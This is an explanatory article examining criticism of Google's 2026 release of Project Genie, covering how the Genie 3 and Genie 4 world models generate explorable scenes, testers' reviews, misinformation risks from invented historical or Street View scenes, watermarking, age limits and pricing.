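# Criticism of Google's public release of Project Genie

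## What did Google release in January 2026, and who could use it?

Project Genie is a web tool from Google Labs, which releases Google's experimental products. It turns a user's written description or picture into a short scene that the user can walk, drive or fly through with the keyboard. Google opened it on 29 January 2026 to adults in the United States who paid for Google AI Ultra, the company's most expensive AI subscription. Before that, only invited testers had access to the model behind it. The scenes are not videos or conventional games, and much of the criticism that followed depends on this.

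The model is Genie 3, a world model built by Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory. A world model is an AI model that predicts how an environment changes over time and in response to actions. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Shlomi Fruchter and Jack Parker-Holder, who lead the Genie work, compare it to a language model. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and learns a good deal about language in the process, while a world model learns to predict what happens next in a scene, given what someone in the scene does. Genie 3's scenes are purely visual, so each prediction is a picture. The term "world model" is older than Genie, and Parker-Holder credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with making it popular.

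*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), the August 2025 announcement, presents the model largely as a practice ground for AI agents (programs that pursue a goal by taking actions) rather than as a tool for games. Parker-Holder and Fruchter placed SIMA, a DeepMind agent for 3D virtual settings, in worlds that Genie 3 had generated, gave it goals, and let it send movement commands. Genie 3 generated the result of each command without being given the goals. In Project Genie, a paying subscriber sends the commands instead of an agent.

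### How Genie 3 makes a world

The model "generates one frame at a time", Fruchter said in TechCrunch's *DeepMind reveals Genie 3, a world model* (2025). A frame is one still picture in the moving image. The model starts from the written description and, usually, an opening image. When the user presses a key, such as the one for walking forward, the model computes the next frame from the description, the frames so far and that key press. The new frame appears on the screen, and the model uses it to compute later ones. At 24 frames a second, the model has about 42 milliseconds to produce each frame.

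Ordinary video is easier to generate than Genie 3's worlds because a model can work out the whole clip together. Genie 3 can't do that because later frames depend on keys the user has not yet pressed. Each frame is also based on earlier ones, so a small mistake, such as a window slightly out of place, can grow. Parker-Holder and Fruchter nonetheless report that the worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory that reaches back about one minute. In their example, the trees to the left of a Greek temple look the same after passing out of view and returning. They describe this consistency as "emergent", meaning that it came from training rather than from a component designed to produce it.

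Genie 3 works only from the description, the frames it has already made and what it learned in training. It doesn't store a map of the place or a list of the things in it. Some other methods for building explorable scenes, such as NeRFs and Gaussian splatting, use an explicit 3D representation, which keeps the scene consistent.

When a developer puts a crate in a room using a game engine, such as Unity or Unreal, the engine records the crate's shape, position and weight, along with rules for what happens when something hits it. Many times a second, the engine applies the rules, updates the records and draws a picture from them. If the player turns away for an hour, the crate will still be wherever the record places it. In Genie 3, by contrast, the crate is a patch of pixels in recent frames. Fruchter gives the example of a ball on the floor. If the user bumps into it, it rolls "with no game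 engine running in the background", because the model predicts that a ball would roll.

A game engine can save a game and reload it exactly as it was, but Project Genie can only run the same prompts again, and Google warns users that the result may differ. An engine also stores a player's score as a number. Genie 3 doesn't, so a scoreboard in one of its worlds would only be an image, and quite possibly an illegible one, since the model often draws clear text only when the description supplies the words. However, an engine needs someone to make objects such as rooms and crates first, while Genie 3 can generate them from a one-sentence description.

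The successor model, Genie 4, has kept the same basic design. It generates its picture frame by frame over a sliding window and builds no lasting 3D objects, according to *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Users can't return to a session after it ends.

### One session, and its limits

Project Genie combines Google's Genie 3 with Gemini, the company's general-purpose model, and Nano Banana Pro, its model for making and editing images. In the launch post, *Project Genie*, Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) call the first step "world sketching". The user describes an environment and a character, optionally starting from a picture, and chooses how the character moves, such as by walking or flying. Parker-Holder suggests a photo of a dog on a beach, with text about how choppy the sea is. Nano Banana Pro then creates a still image of the world, which the user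 can edit before entering. The user also chooses between a first-person view, through the character's eyes, and a third-person view, which keeps the character on screen.

Google's help page, *Get started with Project Genie*, describes the rest of the procedure as it was before Genie 4. At busy times users wait in a queue, and when their turn comes they have 30 seconds to set up a world. The world takes a few moments to generate, and exploration then starts automatically. The W, A, S and D keys move the character, the space bar makes it jump or rise, and the arrow keys turn the camera. Google lists no key for picking up, opening or using objects. A bar at the top of the screen shows how much time remains.

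When the time is up, the user can download a video of the trip, run the prompts again or start a new world. A developer cannot load the video into a game engine as a level. Google also provided a gallery of ready-made worlds, which users can "remix" by building on the prompts behind them.

At launch, Project Genie limited each exploration to 60 seconds, although the underlying model could already run for a few minutes. DeepMind linked the limit to the computing power needed to generate a world in real time and the dedicated hardware each session uses, according to *Google DeepMind Rolls Out Project Genie to AI Ultra Subscribers*, a summary of the launch coverage from the news aggregator Particle.news. The limit also happens to match the model's visual memory of about a minute, so a session ended at roughly the point when the model would have lost access to its first frames.

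According to the same summary, Project Genie's picture was about 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels; SiliconANGLE, 2025) at 20 to 24 frames a second, so a full session had at most 1,440 frames. Genie 2, the model before Genie 3, managed 360p for up to 20 seconds.

Google's launch post lists "promptable events", which the company had shown in August, among the Genie 3 abilities that the prototype did not yet include. These let a user type an instruction while the world is running, to change the weather or add an object or character. Subscribers exploring a world could not change it this way until Genie 4.

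### Who got access, when, and at what price

Google had given some outsiders access to Genie 3 almost six months before the launch. On 5 August 2025, Google DeepMind announced it as a limited research preview for "a small cohort of academics and creators", the first of what Google calls its trusted testers. Access was by invitation, and the announcement gave no price.

From 29 January 2026, access to Project Genie required a subscription to Google AI Ultra, which SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Project Genie virtual world generator* (2026) lists at $250 a month. Google sold Project Genie only as part of this plan, which also included higher usage limits on its other AI products, 30 terabytes of storage and a faster version of Antigravity, its coding tool. Users had to be at least 18 and in the United States, and the business version of the plan did not include Project Genie. Google called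 the tool an "experimental research prototype". According to the help page, creating worlds did not use up a subscriber's monthly AI credits. People without a subscription could view worlds in the gallery but not make them.

On 19 May 2026, Rivas, Herbert and Segaran (2026), in *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*, announced a gradual rollout to adult Ultra subscribers worldwide and the option to start a world from Street View imagery. In *Everything new in our Google AI subscriptions*, a post from its I/O developer conference, Google (2026) also cut the top Ultra plan from $250 to $200 a month and added an Ultra plan at $100. Only the $200 plan included Project Genie, so the price of access fell by a fifth. Headlines could mislead on this point. Engadget's *The Google AI Ultra plan now starts at $100 a month* opens with the price being cut by half and explains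 further down that Project Genie requires the $200 plan.

Genie 4 went through the same stages much faster. Google announced it on 27 October 2026, and Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reported the next day that only selected trusted testers could use it. On 18 November, Google opened it to eligible Ultra subscribers through Project Genie (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Members of AI Pro, a plan that cost $20 a month in May, could join a waiting list. Genie 3 stayed available, with sessions of up to three minutes. Schock (2026), in *Genie 4*, pointed out that Google's announcement named no price or countries, so Google's last known price for a plan that includes Project Genie is the $200 from May.

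Developers got the model a day after subscribers. Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) is dated 19 November. The Gemini API lets other companies' software send requests to Google's models for a charge per use, so from that day developers could build products on Genie 4 without an Ultra subscription. 凤凰网 reports a price of $17.50 per million tokens of video, a token being the unit Google uses to measure a model's output. Each frame counts as 240 tokens, so at 24 frames a second, exploration uses 5,760 tokens and costs about 10 cents per second, or $6.05 per minute. Google offered no free tier and capped sessions at 120 seconds, so the longest session costs about $12.

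The developer rate is high compared with the subscription, since $200 buys only about 33 minutes of Genie 4. That rate isn't Google's own cost of running the model, and subscribers in January had a different model. But it may help explain why Google rationed the tool by the minute and kept it in its most expensive plan.

The objections began with the January release. Some critics thought Google had gone too far by opening such a model to the public at all. Others complained that users could make close copies of protected games, or feared for game developers' jobs, and a fall in the shares of several game companies added to the alarm. Critics also objected to the label "research prototype", which seemed odd for something Google offered through a $250 subscription. Some people who tried the tool thought it was too weak to justify the fuss.

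## How well did the released tool work?

People who tried Project Genie in January and early February found that its worlds could look convincing but were frustrating to play in. Gizmodo joked that Google had made a new world to play in, "but only for a minute". People who feared for game developers' jobs, by contrast, assumed that the tool was powerful or soon would be.

### What testers found

Jay Peters, a senior reporter at the technology site The Verge, got access in launch week and published his review, *Google's AI helped me make bad Nintendo knockoffs* (2026), on the day of the release.

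Rollerball, one of the ready-made worlds Peters tried, has a blue ball that leaves a trail of paint as the user rolls it around a snowy landscape. The ball occasionally stopped leaving paint. Peters also sometimes found no paint where he had already rolled, which means the model failed to reproduce something it had already drawn. A short memory probably doesn't explain the missing paint, since Genie 3's visual memory of about a minute covered roughly the whole session.

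Peters had more fun in another of Google's worlds, Backyard Racetrack, because it had a track to follow. Near the end of the session, though, part of the track turned into grass. A world he made in the style of a Nintendo game briefly contained two copies of its hero. He felt that he couldn't trust the worlds to stay the same from moment to moment.

He also noticed input lag, the delay between pressing a key and seeing the result. It was worse than the lag he sometimes gets in cloud gaming, where a distant server runs an ordinary game and streams the picture to the player. Project Genie also runs remotely, on Google's hardware, so a weak connection adds to the delay. Peters said his office Wi-Fi was generally poor, and although he still had lag when he moved closer to the router, he couldn't rule out the Wi-Fi as a cause. Rivas and colleagues warned in Google's launch post that characters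 could be hard to control and slow to respond, which suggests that the tool was at least partly responsible.

Wi-Fi is a less likely explanation for the other faults. Occasionally Peters could turn the camera but couldn't move his character at all, although both kinds of key press travelled over the same connection. A bad connection also can't explain why a road turned into grass, because it can delay or blur a picture but not change what the picture shows.

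Even without these faults, Peters could only have rolled, walked or jumped around, as the worlds had no sound, score or goals. He thought Project Genie was better than some AI-generated worlds he had tried the year before, but much worse than a handmade game.

A few days after the launch, Starling Lab (2026), based at Stanford, described a more impressive session. Its tester started from a 1930s photograph of migrant workers and walked into the scene towards a shack. When the tester turned around, the model showed a view that was not in the photograph. The model had invented this view, but its dusty detail suited the period and it looked like more documentation of the same place.

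This is consistent with Peters's review because the two tests put different demands on the model. Starling Lab's tester looked at new surroundings, which only had to be plausible, since a user can't tell whether an invented view matches what stood behind the photographer in the 1930s. Peters returned to places the model had already drawn, where any change, such as a streak of paint disappearing, is an easily visible mistake.

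### Why errors build up

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* explains that Genie 3 is "autoregressive", meaning it bases each frame on earlier ones. Small mistakes can therefore grow. In Backyard Racetrack, a little green at the edge of the track may have spread this way, though one session isn't enough to confirm it.

Even a very low error rate matters over a full session's 1,440 frames, each of which is a separate prediction. Suppose that each prediction keeps an object, such as a crate, correct with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that the crate is correct for the whole minute is then

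0.999^1440 ≈ 0.24, or about 24%.

Over two minutes, or 2,880 predictions, the chance that a crate survives falls to about 6%. Half of the crates would go wrong within the first 29 seconds. If errors were a tenth as frequent, so that a crate had a 0.9999 probability of surviving each frame, about 87% of crates would survive one minute and 75% would survive two.

These probabilities are invented for illustration, and the assumption of independence is unrealistic. Genie 3 can easily redraw a crate that has been in plain view for the last hundred frames, but the task is harder when the crate reappears after half a minute behind a wall. Real errors therefore probably cluster at moments like these, and Peters's missing paint fits that pattern. The calculation also treats every error as permanent, but the extra hero in Peters's Nintendo-style world soon disappeared.

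Still, the calculation shows why a model that does well for a few seconds can fail over a longer session. People often play ordinary games for an hour or more. Under the same assumptions, the model could make only about one error in every 820,000 frames for a crate to have a 90% chance of lasting an hour.

### Could such a tool ever make good games?

In February, Peters argued in *AI can't make good video game worlds yet* that AI tools might never match the game worlds that people make. Project Genie's worlds seemed rudimentary to him, with sloppy physics. He pointed out that software has generated game worlds for decades, from *Rogue* in 1980 to *Minecraft* today, but that human developers write the rules that the software follows and work hard to make the results interesting to explore and full of things to do.

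Peters's main argument would apply even to a much better model. He says that an AI tool that could generate worlds as responsive and as interesting to explore as those of a home console game would still not be enough, because the best games also have engaging play and original art, sound, writing and characters. Developers can spend years getting these parts to work together.

AI-generated video also started out poor and improved quickly. Peters acknowledges that improvement and expects game-making tools to improve too, but he argues that games are more complex because they have more variables to account for. A game has to work whatever the player decides to do, not just look right along one path as a video does.

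Peters makes a good case that a better Genie would not be a good game by itself. Even if a racetrack never turned into grass, players would still need a reason to race on it. The suggestion that AI might never make games as good as people can is much weaker. Project Genie lacked goals and rules because Google had built a tool for generating places, so their absence is weak evidence about whether another AI system could supply them. Games are more complex than video, which is a reason to expect slower progress, but Peters doesn't show that AI will never match what people can make.

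After Google's I/O conference in May 2026, Parker-Holder and Diego Rivas, a product manager at DeepMind, discussed the state of the model in heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*. The title compares world models with large language models in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The team was thinking primarily of robotics and of simulating disasters, rather than of making games. Consistency matters for robots too, since a robot can't learn to fetch a cup in a world where the cup changes or disappears.

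### What changed by November

By November, Genie 3 could start from a 360-degree panorama, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026). With an ordinary photograph, the model has to invent whatever is behind the user, as it did for Starling Lab. A panorama covers every direction, so the model has less to invent when the user first turns around. It still has to invent whatever is around the next corner, and it can make mistakes when the user comes back.

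Genie 4 made several of the January complaints out of date. Its worlds have sound, including background noise, music and characters who can talk to the user. The model predicts the sound together with the picture, rather than having a separate system add it afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* ("Google's world model Genie 4 seems strong, but can it only last two minutes?", 2026). Google says the sound's accuracy still needs work.

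Users can also change a world while they are in it. 凤凰网 describes a test clip on X of a mouse in a suit at a Victorian tea table. The tester typed instructions for a porcupine to walk past and for the mouse to grow wings and take off. The mouse grew wings, flew up and landed on a coffee cup. The tester could also steer the mouse and switch between first-person and third-person views, and the scene stayed coherent. But the tester had asked for one porcupine, and a row of them walked past behind the cup.

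Google has also tried to make events follow one another more sensibly. For example, a stove fire should produce smoke and then set off the sprinklers. In Genie 4, a version of Gemini plans such sequences while the world is running and checks new frames to see whether each step has happened, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026). This could help with Peters's complaint that there was nothing to do, because users can now set events in motion and watch the consequences. But it doesn't turn a world into a game. The model can draw the coin-like targets on a ski slope described in a sample prompt on Google's Genie 4 page, but a game would also have to keep score.

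The one-minute limit is out of date for Genie 3, which now allows three minutes. Sources differ on Genie 4. 凤凰网, citing The Verge, reported in October that its scenes stayed coherent for up to two minutes, and Google lets developers run sessions of that length. Google's Genie 4 page, however, gives the limit as "around a minute of continuous interaction". Under either figure, subscribers get shorter sessions with Genie 4 than with Genie 3.

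A longer session also gives errors more time to build up. Three minutes is 4,320 frames, and in the invented example above, only about 1% of crates would last that long. If Genie 3 still uses only about a minute of earlier frames, a user can now leave a place, return after the model has lost access to the frames that showed it, and find something different there.

Peters's complaint about consistency still applies to Genie 4, at least in part. Google says that objects and visual details can change over time. The problem gets worse in longer sessions, after several complicated edits, and when the user moves around a scene, all of which people would naturally do when playing in a world.

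Some of the errors are visible in Google's own launch clips. Popular AI collected examples from viewers on the discussion site Hacker News. In a scene with dragons, a second castle appeared as the camera moved, and a castle tower changed from square to round within about 11 seconds. In another clip, of a couple on a motorcycle, one rider had no helmet at first but wore one later. Google's prompt asked for a driver without a helmet and a passenger with one, so the clip departed from the prompt at some point, whichever rider the viewers meant.

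These are viewers' observations and not a controlled test, as Popular AI points out, so they don't show how often such errors happen. But Google chose these clips to advertise the model and shortened them, so a typical full session probably contains at least as many errors. The clips also don't show whether the model has learned some internal representation of a scene's layout, because it could have one and still use it unreliably.

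Popular AI suggests a better test. The tester would put an object behind a wall, walk away, then come back and check whether the same object was still there. The tester would also repeat the same collision under different conditions, and have an AI agent pick up an object, put it down and return to it later. Counting the failures over many runs would give an error rate, which neither Peters's review nor Google's clips can provide. The test would also separate picture quality from the reliability of the world, and the difference between the two made Starling Lab's session look so much better than Peters's.

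It is harder to say whether Google has fixed the lag and the loss of control. Google's list of Genie 4's limitations mentions neither problem, but that is weak evidence that they are gone. Most of the public evidence comes from Google's clips and from early testers in October, and independent tests of the version that subscribers received on 18 November are hard to find. Videos of sessions are also a poor guide to lag, because viewers usually can't see when the player pressed each key.

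## Did Google go too far by opening Genie 3 to the public?

An opinion piece on the Dutch technology site Androidplanet argued that Google went too far by making Genie 3 public. "Too far" could mean that such a tool is harmful when the public can use it, that Google released it too early, or that Google gave too many people access. Each claim needs its own evidence. Better safeguards might have been enough if Google was only too early, but a few more months of testing would not have helped much if the ability to generate such worlds is harmful in itself.

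### Could people mistake an invented scene for a real one?

The best evidence that Project Genie could do harm comes from Starling Lab's *World Model News* (2026), which describes a session inside a 1930s photograph by Dorothea Lange, best known for her pictures of migrant workers during the Great Depression. For about the first 30 seconds, the lighting, buildings and period details fitted together. Textures and shapes then became less distinct, but the tester thought a casual viewer could easily take the scene for a real place. Only someone who knew Lange's photograph could have told which parts the model had made up.

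The model has to make up most of a world it generates from a photograph. A typical photograph takes in perhaps 50 of the 360 degrees around the camera. If a user turns in a full circle in place, the photograph can account for only about 14% of the view, and the model supplies the other 86%. Walking forward increases the invented share because it reveals the far sides of objects photographed only from the front.

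Other ways of turning photographs into 3D scenes stay closer to what was photographed. Gaussian splatting takes its shapes and colours from dozens or hundreds of pictures of a real place, as Starling Lab explains. Apple's SHARP, like Project Genie, needs only one photograph, but it just adds depth to what the photograph shows, and the illusion breaks when the user moves well outside the original view. That failure is useful because viewers can see where the photograph ends, whereas Genie 3 continues the scene past the edge with no visible join.

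Google promotes historical scenes as one of the tool's uses. In an interview that Google published, Parker-Holder imagined a teacher leading 35 inattentive pupils around ancient Rome and asking a passer-by what was going on. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, the product page for Genie 3, also suggests Rome. Pupils could learn something false from such a scene, even knowing that nobody filmed ancient Rome, because the model fills the streets with whatever seems plausible. Parker-Holder said that the team could make the model more historically accurate but didn't explain how. The 1930s are a riskier setting than Rome because an invented scene could pass for a real photograph or film from the period.

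### Worlds that start from real streets

In May 2026 Google let subscribers start a world from Street View, its collection of street-level photographs. The user taps a map pin, picks a place in the United States, describes a character and can add a style such as "Stone Age". Genie 3 then generates a world starting from photographs of that place. The feature relies on Maps Imagery Grounding, according to heise online's *Google's 3D world generator now creates real places from Street View* (2026). Google had introduced that tool in April to anchor AI images in real street views.

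Google's main example is the Golden Gate Bridge under the sea, which nobody will mistake for real footage. But Rivas and colleagues also suggest exploring what the Fort Worth Stockyards in Texas might have looked like in the 1920s, with saloons, vintage cars and trading posts, in a style called "B&W film". Street View imagery goes back only about 20 years, so the model has to invent whatever makes the scene look a century old. Google is careful to write "might have looked like", but a downloaded video of the walk would look like old film and wouldn't include that caveat. The style is also optional, so a user can ask for a present-day street with nothing obviously fantastic in it.

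In May the results were not very convincing. Rivas cautioned that they looked more like a video game than a photograph, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind plugs Street View into its world model*, and in one demonstration a character ran through a row of cacti without consequence. Google also limited the feature to US locations, although Street View covers 110 countries, and its help page excludes places that don't meet its Street View imagery policy. That policy now covers AI uses of the pictures, and Google promises to handle them in line with its privacy commitments. Privacy rules can protect the people and homes in the photographs, but a false picture of a street can mislead viewers even if it shows no one's face.

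The feature is useful for training machines. Waymo, the self-driving car company, already uses Genie 3 in one of its simulators to practise for rare events such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, and real street views could make the practice more realistic. That is a good reason for Google to build the feature but not to sell it to the public, because Waymo's use of Genie doesn't depend on subscribers. Parker-Holder's case for ordinary users was that exploring is fun.

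Google was more cautious with a related tool. By the end of July 2026, it had paused a feature for making AI satellite images (Michigan Public, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026). Early in the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian media had carried fake pictures of a damaged US base in Bahrain, apparently made with Google Earth images and Google AI. Real satellite images later showed different damage to the base. Godin, who was interviewed for the report, thought that combining the tools in a single click would make such fakes spread faster, and expected governments to dismiss real satellite images as fake more often. To illustrate the problem, NPR generated a picture of floodwater around the US Capitol.

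Genie made none of these images, and a fake satellite picture is probably harder to expose than a fake street scene, since residents can say whether their street is flooded but few people can check what a military base looks like from above. Still, the Street View feature also combines Google's pictures of real places with Google's AI, and the Bahrain images suggest that some people will misuse the combination.

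There appears to be no documented case of anyone passing off a Project Genie scene as a record of a real place. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people had access in the first months and a successful fake would go unnoticed.

A better reason to doubt that Genie 3 added much danger is that forgers already had better tools. Parker-Holder estimated in May that interactive worlds were six to 12 months behind generated video in accuracy. Google's help page advises users who can't control their character in a real-world scene to try a more game-like version. Unlike a video, Genie lets users look around a scene, but when they download a session and post it, their audience sees an ordinary clip. Anyone who only wanted the clip could have made a more accurate one with a video generator. Starling Lab's test therefore strongly supports labelling Genie's recordings but gives little reason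 to keep the model private.

### Did the recordings carry a label?

Starling Lab found no visible mark, metadata or C2PA content credential in the output. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a record of a file's origin and editing history. Starling Lab concluded that if someone posted a recorded walk through the Lange scene without explanation, nothing in the file would help a journalist or archivist distinguish it from footage of a real place.

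That conclusion may be too strong. Google's SynthID watermark is a pattern in the picture or sound that software can detect but people can't perceive. Google stated in *Veo 3 nu ook in Nederland* ("Veo 3 now also in the Netherlands") that it adds SynthID to everything its generative AI models make. If that includes Genie 3, the recordings did contain a mark. Starling Lab doesn't report having looked for one. However, neither Google's launch post for Project Genie nor its Genie 3 product page mentions SynthID. On its page for the next model, Genie 4, Google explicitly promises SynthID in all video and audio the model generates.

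A viewer can check a video for SynthID by uploading it to the Gemini app and asking whether Google AI made it. Gemini scans the picture and sound for the watermark and, according to Google, reports which segments contain AI-generated material. An archivist could learn from a positive result that the Dust Bowl walk was synthetic, but a negative result wouldn't show that a clip was real, since it could come from an AI tool that doesn't use SynthID.

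The watermark can't show which parts of the scene come from Lange's photograph and which the model added. Genie 3 generates every frame, including those that closely resemble the photograph, so SynthID would mark the whole recording. A viewer needs the original photograph to tell the two apart. A C2PA record could identify it, which is one reason Starling Lab's complaint about missing credentials is still valid even if SynthID was there all along.

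An invisible mark also helps only people who are already suspicious enough to check for it. On 14 August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from images, videos and songs made with Gemini, though SynthID and the C2PA data remain, Digital Pakistan reported. The change did not apply to Genie, but it suggests that Google expects software, rather than viewers, to identify AI-generated media.

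### Was January 2026 too early?

Google had itself given reasons for caution. When Parker-Holder and Fruchter announced Genie 3 in August 2025, they wrote that its open-ended, real-time abilities "introduce new challenges for safety and responsibility". They didn't specify the challenges, but one is clearly moderating images as they are generated. A company that offers an image generator can check each finished picture before the user sees it. Genie 3 has about 42 milliseconds to produce each frame, and any check has to keep up with that rate. No one can predict where the user will turn next, so something objectionable could appear halfway through a session that began with a harmless prompt.

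Google responded in August by collecting feedback from its first invited testers and studying the risks and how to reduce them. By January it wanted a wider group. Rivas and colleagues wrote that the testers had "uncovered entirely new ways to use" Genie 3, and Google hoped subscribers would show how people would use world models in research and media. Some early testers had tried out ideas for games, and filmmakers were interested in exploring settings for their films. Google Labs states the general principle: "We must give people an opportunity to experience the technology first hand". It also concedes that its protections haven't eliminated the risk of inaccurate or inappropriate output.

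Starling Lab's test partly supports this principle. A group that a company picks won't think of everything, and the lab, which specialises in the authenticity of records, published a useful warning once the tool was public.

But Starling Lab published that warning on 2 February, four days after the launch. Google had been showing historical settings since August and had spent almost six months with its trusted testers. Its preparation does not seem thorough, because either the testers missed a problem that an outsider found within days, or Google knew about it and launched without a visible label.

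The launch post doesn't help decide between these. Its passage on building responsibly lists three known weaknesses, but all are about quality, such as worlds that don't look true to life. Google didn't report what risks the testers had found or what it had done about them.

Google had some safeguards besides the adults-only rule. On its help page, it mentions precautions to protect minors and uploaded photos of people, warns that the tool may refuse certain requests, and explains how to flag an offensive result. The precautions in place by early February still let Starling Lab's tester upload a photograph of migrant workers and walk into it. Allowing this may have been right for a famous historical picture, but Google doesn't explain which photos of people it allows. Creative Bloq's *Can Google's Project Genie really 'make Mario and Zelda games'* found at launch that the tool seemed to have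 few controls and that early users were already imitating Nintendo's games.

Google probably released Project Genie too early, in the limited sense that it hadn't dealt with a foreseeable problem or told the public what its testing had found. Putting a visible mark on downloaded videos and publishing a short account of the risks would have answered most of this objection without keeping the model private.

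The complaint about haste applies more strongly to Genie 4. Genie 3 spent 177 days with invited testers before subscribers could use it. Genie 4, which is more realistic and has sound, had about three weeks between its announcement and the wider release that Rivas and Kumar described. On its Genie 4 page, Google describes combining photorealism with real-time generation as a new area of research that it wants to open up responsibly. The page mentions rigorous internal safety evaluations but gives no results. Google could reasonably reply that more than nine months of public use of Genie 3 had taught it what to look for, but that reply is harder to accept because Google hasn't published what it learned.

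### Did too many people get access?

It is hard to argue that access was too wide in January, when Project Genie was open only to American adults on a $250 plan. Androidplanet's readers in the Netherlands could not use it then, and may not have been able to after the "global" rollout in May either. Google Labs' list of supported countries had more than 100 entries in September 2026, but included no member of the European Union.

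Some people complained instead that Google hadn't opened Genie 3 widely enough. Gizmodo made fun of the "low, low price of $250 per month", and Starling Lab pointed readers who would rather not pay to other tools.

A high price is a poor safeguard. It keeps out the teachers and students whom Google names as likely beneficiaries, and it makes independent testing more expensive. It would do little to deter a government or a well-funded propagandist. The price does reduce the number of casual users, and so the number of careless or malicious clips, but it excludes people who can't afford it, whether or not they would misuse the tool.

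Google also could not have kept this ability from the public. Starling Lab listed a free web demonstration from the company Odyssey, two open-source models that people can run on their own computers, and commercial or open products from World Labs and Tencent. According to Starling Lab, none of these tools attached a record of origin to its output. They may have been worse than Genie 3, though, since Justine Moore, an early user quoted by Gizmodo, found Genie 3 unlike any other real-time world model she had tried. A narrower release might therefore have delayed the most convincing scenes, but probably not for long.

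Access has become much wider since Google offered Genie 4 to developers in November. Subscribers who open Project Genie at least know that the scene is synthetic and can read Google's warnings about accuracy. Developers can now build the same model into a history app or a virtual tour, and people using it may not see the warnings or Google's name. Google has promised to mark that output with SynthID too, but users would have to suspect something was wrong before they thought to check.

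## What do the 18+ limit and the "research prototype" label do?

Google opened Project Genie only to adults and called it an "experimental research prototype". The age limit restricts who may make a world, while the label affects what users expect. Google could have sold a finished product only to adults, or let teenagers try a prototype, so a good reason for one choice doesn't justify the other.

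### Who has to be 18, and why?

Google tells users on Project Genie's help page, "You must be 18 years of age or older." The same rule covers the Google Labs site, which hosts the tool, "and all of its tools", according to the site's FAQ. Google kept the limit when it opened Project Genie to subscribers worldwide in May.

Google doesn't explain the 18+ limit in the FAQ, on the help page or in the launch post. The FAQ suggests that Google bars minors from everything on this experimental site, whatever a particular tool does, so the limit is weak evidence that Google found something in Genie 3 especially unsuitable for teenagers.

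Google's handling of data may partly explain the 18+ limit. Google collects what people type into its Labs tools, what the tools generate and any feedback, and uses this to improve its products and models. Software removes details such as email addresses before trained reviewers read the interactions, which Google keeps for up to 18 months. Users can opt out by turning off their history. Because its staff read users' prompts, Google has an obvious reason to want prompts only from adults, but it doesn't say this is why it set the limit.

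The 18+ limit doesn't mean that Project Genie offers adult content. In launch week, Bellan (2026) reported in *I built marshmallow castles in Google’s new AI world generator* that she couldn't generate anything resembling nudity. Google also forbids users from knowingly generating harmful, illegal or inappropriate material. Its content filter enforces this for adults and would presumably do the same for a 16-year-old.

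Google doesn't explain how it checks a user's age either. Users sign in with a personal Google Account, and Google advises those who can't get in to check that they are using the account with the Ultra membership and are at least 18. This suggests that Google relies on the age recorded for the account. The price of $200 a month is a weak extra check because few 15-year-olds pay that much for software, but one using a parent's signed-in computer would probably get in.

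Google's Gemini app generally has a lower age limit than Project Genie. Users must be old enough to manage their own Google Account, which means 13 in the United States, and some countries have further restrictions for under-18s, according to ConductAtlas' *Minor User Restrictions and Age Requirements*, a summary of the app's privacy notice. The comparison is imperfect because the app's video and image features may have stricter limits, but it suggests that Google bases its age limits partly on the product through which it offers a model, and not only on what the model can do.

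### What the age limit can't do

The 18+ limit applies only to people who make worlds. An adult can download a video of a session and post it anywhere, and Video Games Chronicle's *Google rolls out prototype of Project Genie* noted at launch that users had already started sharing their worlds on social media. A 12-year-old can watch one of these clips without either the child or the adult who posted it breaking Google's rules.

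The 18+ limit is almost useless against the danger that Starling Lab demonstrated, which is that an invented scene can pass for a record of a real place. Adults can make a misleading clip at least as well as teenagers can, and it can fool people of all ages.

The limit does help keep minors out of live sessions, which are harder to moderate than finished videos. A child in a live session could also upload personal photos. Genie 4 strengthens the case for the limit because its worlds can contain talking characters, and a child might respond to them quite differently than to a landscape.

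The age limit restricts the tool's use in education, which Google often mentions as an application. In Parker-Holder's imagined lesson on ancient Rome, the teacher could control the tool and show the city on a projector, but the pupils couldn't explore it themselves. A parent can turn a photo of a child's favourite toy into a world, a use that Peters suggested in his review, but the child isn't supposed to play in it.

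### What developers have to do

When Google offered Genie 4 through the Gemini API in November, developers became partly responsible for keeping minors out. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect in March, requires developers to be at least 18 and prohibits them from using the API in a website or app that is "directed towards or is likely to be accessed by" people under 18.

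Because of the word "likely", a developer can't comply just by writing "adults only" on an app that obviously attracts teenagers. A history app for schools would break the rule, and a virtual tour for a museum's general visitors might. A tool that lets architects walk through a proposed building would be fine. Many people who play games are under 18, so a game developer would need an audience that really was adult.

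Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) had almost the same 18+ wording two years before Project Genie opened. The rule also covers apps that only generate text, so Google didn't write it with Genie in mind. It restricts few of the uses Google now suggests for Genie 4, because most of the people doing that work are adults. 凤凰网 lists those uses as prototyping interactive experiences, visualising spaces, and training robots and AI agents.

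The age limit is probably enforced less strictly in developers' apps than in Project Genie, where each user signs in to Google. In its terms, Google doesn't tell developers how to check their users' ages. It logs prompts and results for a limited time to detect prohibited uses, but it can't tell a user's age from a request to walk through ancient Rome. To enforce the limit, Google would mostly have to notice that an app was attracting children.

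### Is "research prototype" a funny name for a $250 product?

The best-known objection to the label is an aside in PC Gamer's *Google's new AI 'world model' has seemingly spooked videogame investors*. Tyler Wilde, the site's US editor-in-chief, called "experimental research prototype" a "funny name" for something Google was selling access to for $250 a month. Wilde didn't elaborate, but research participants don't usually pay to take part, and customers usually expect a finished product at that price.

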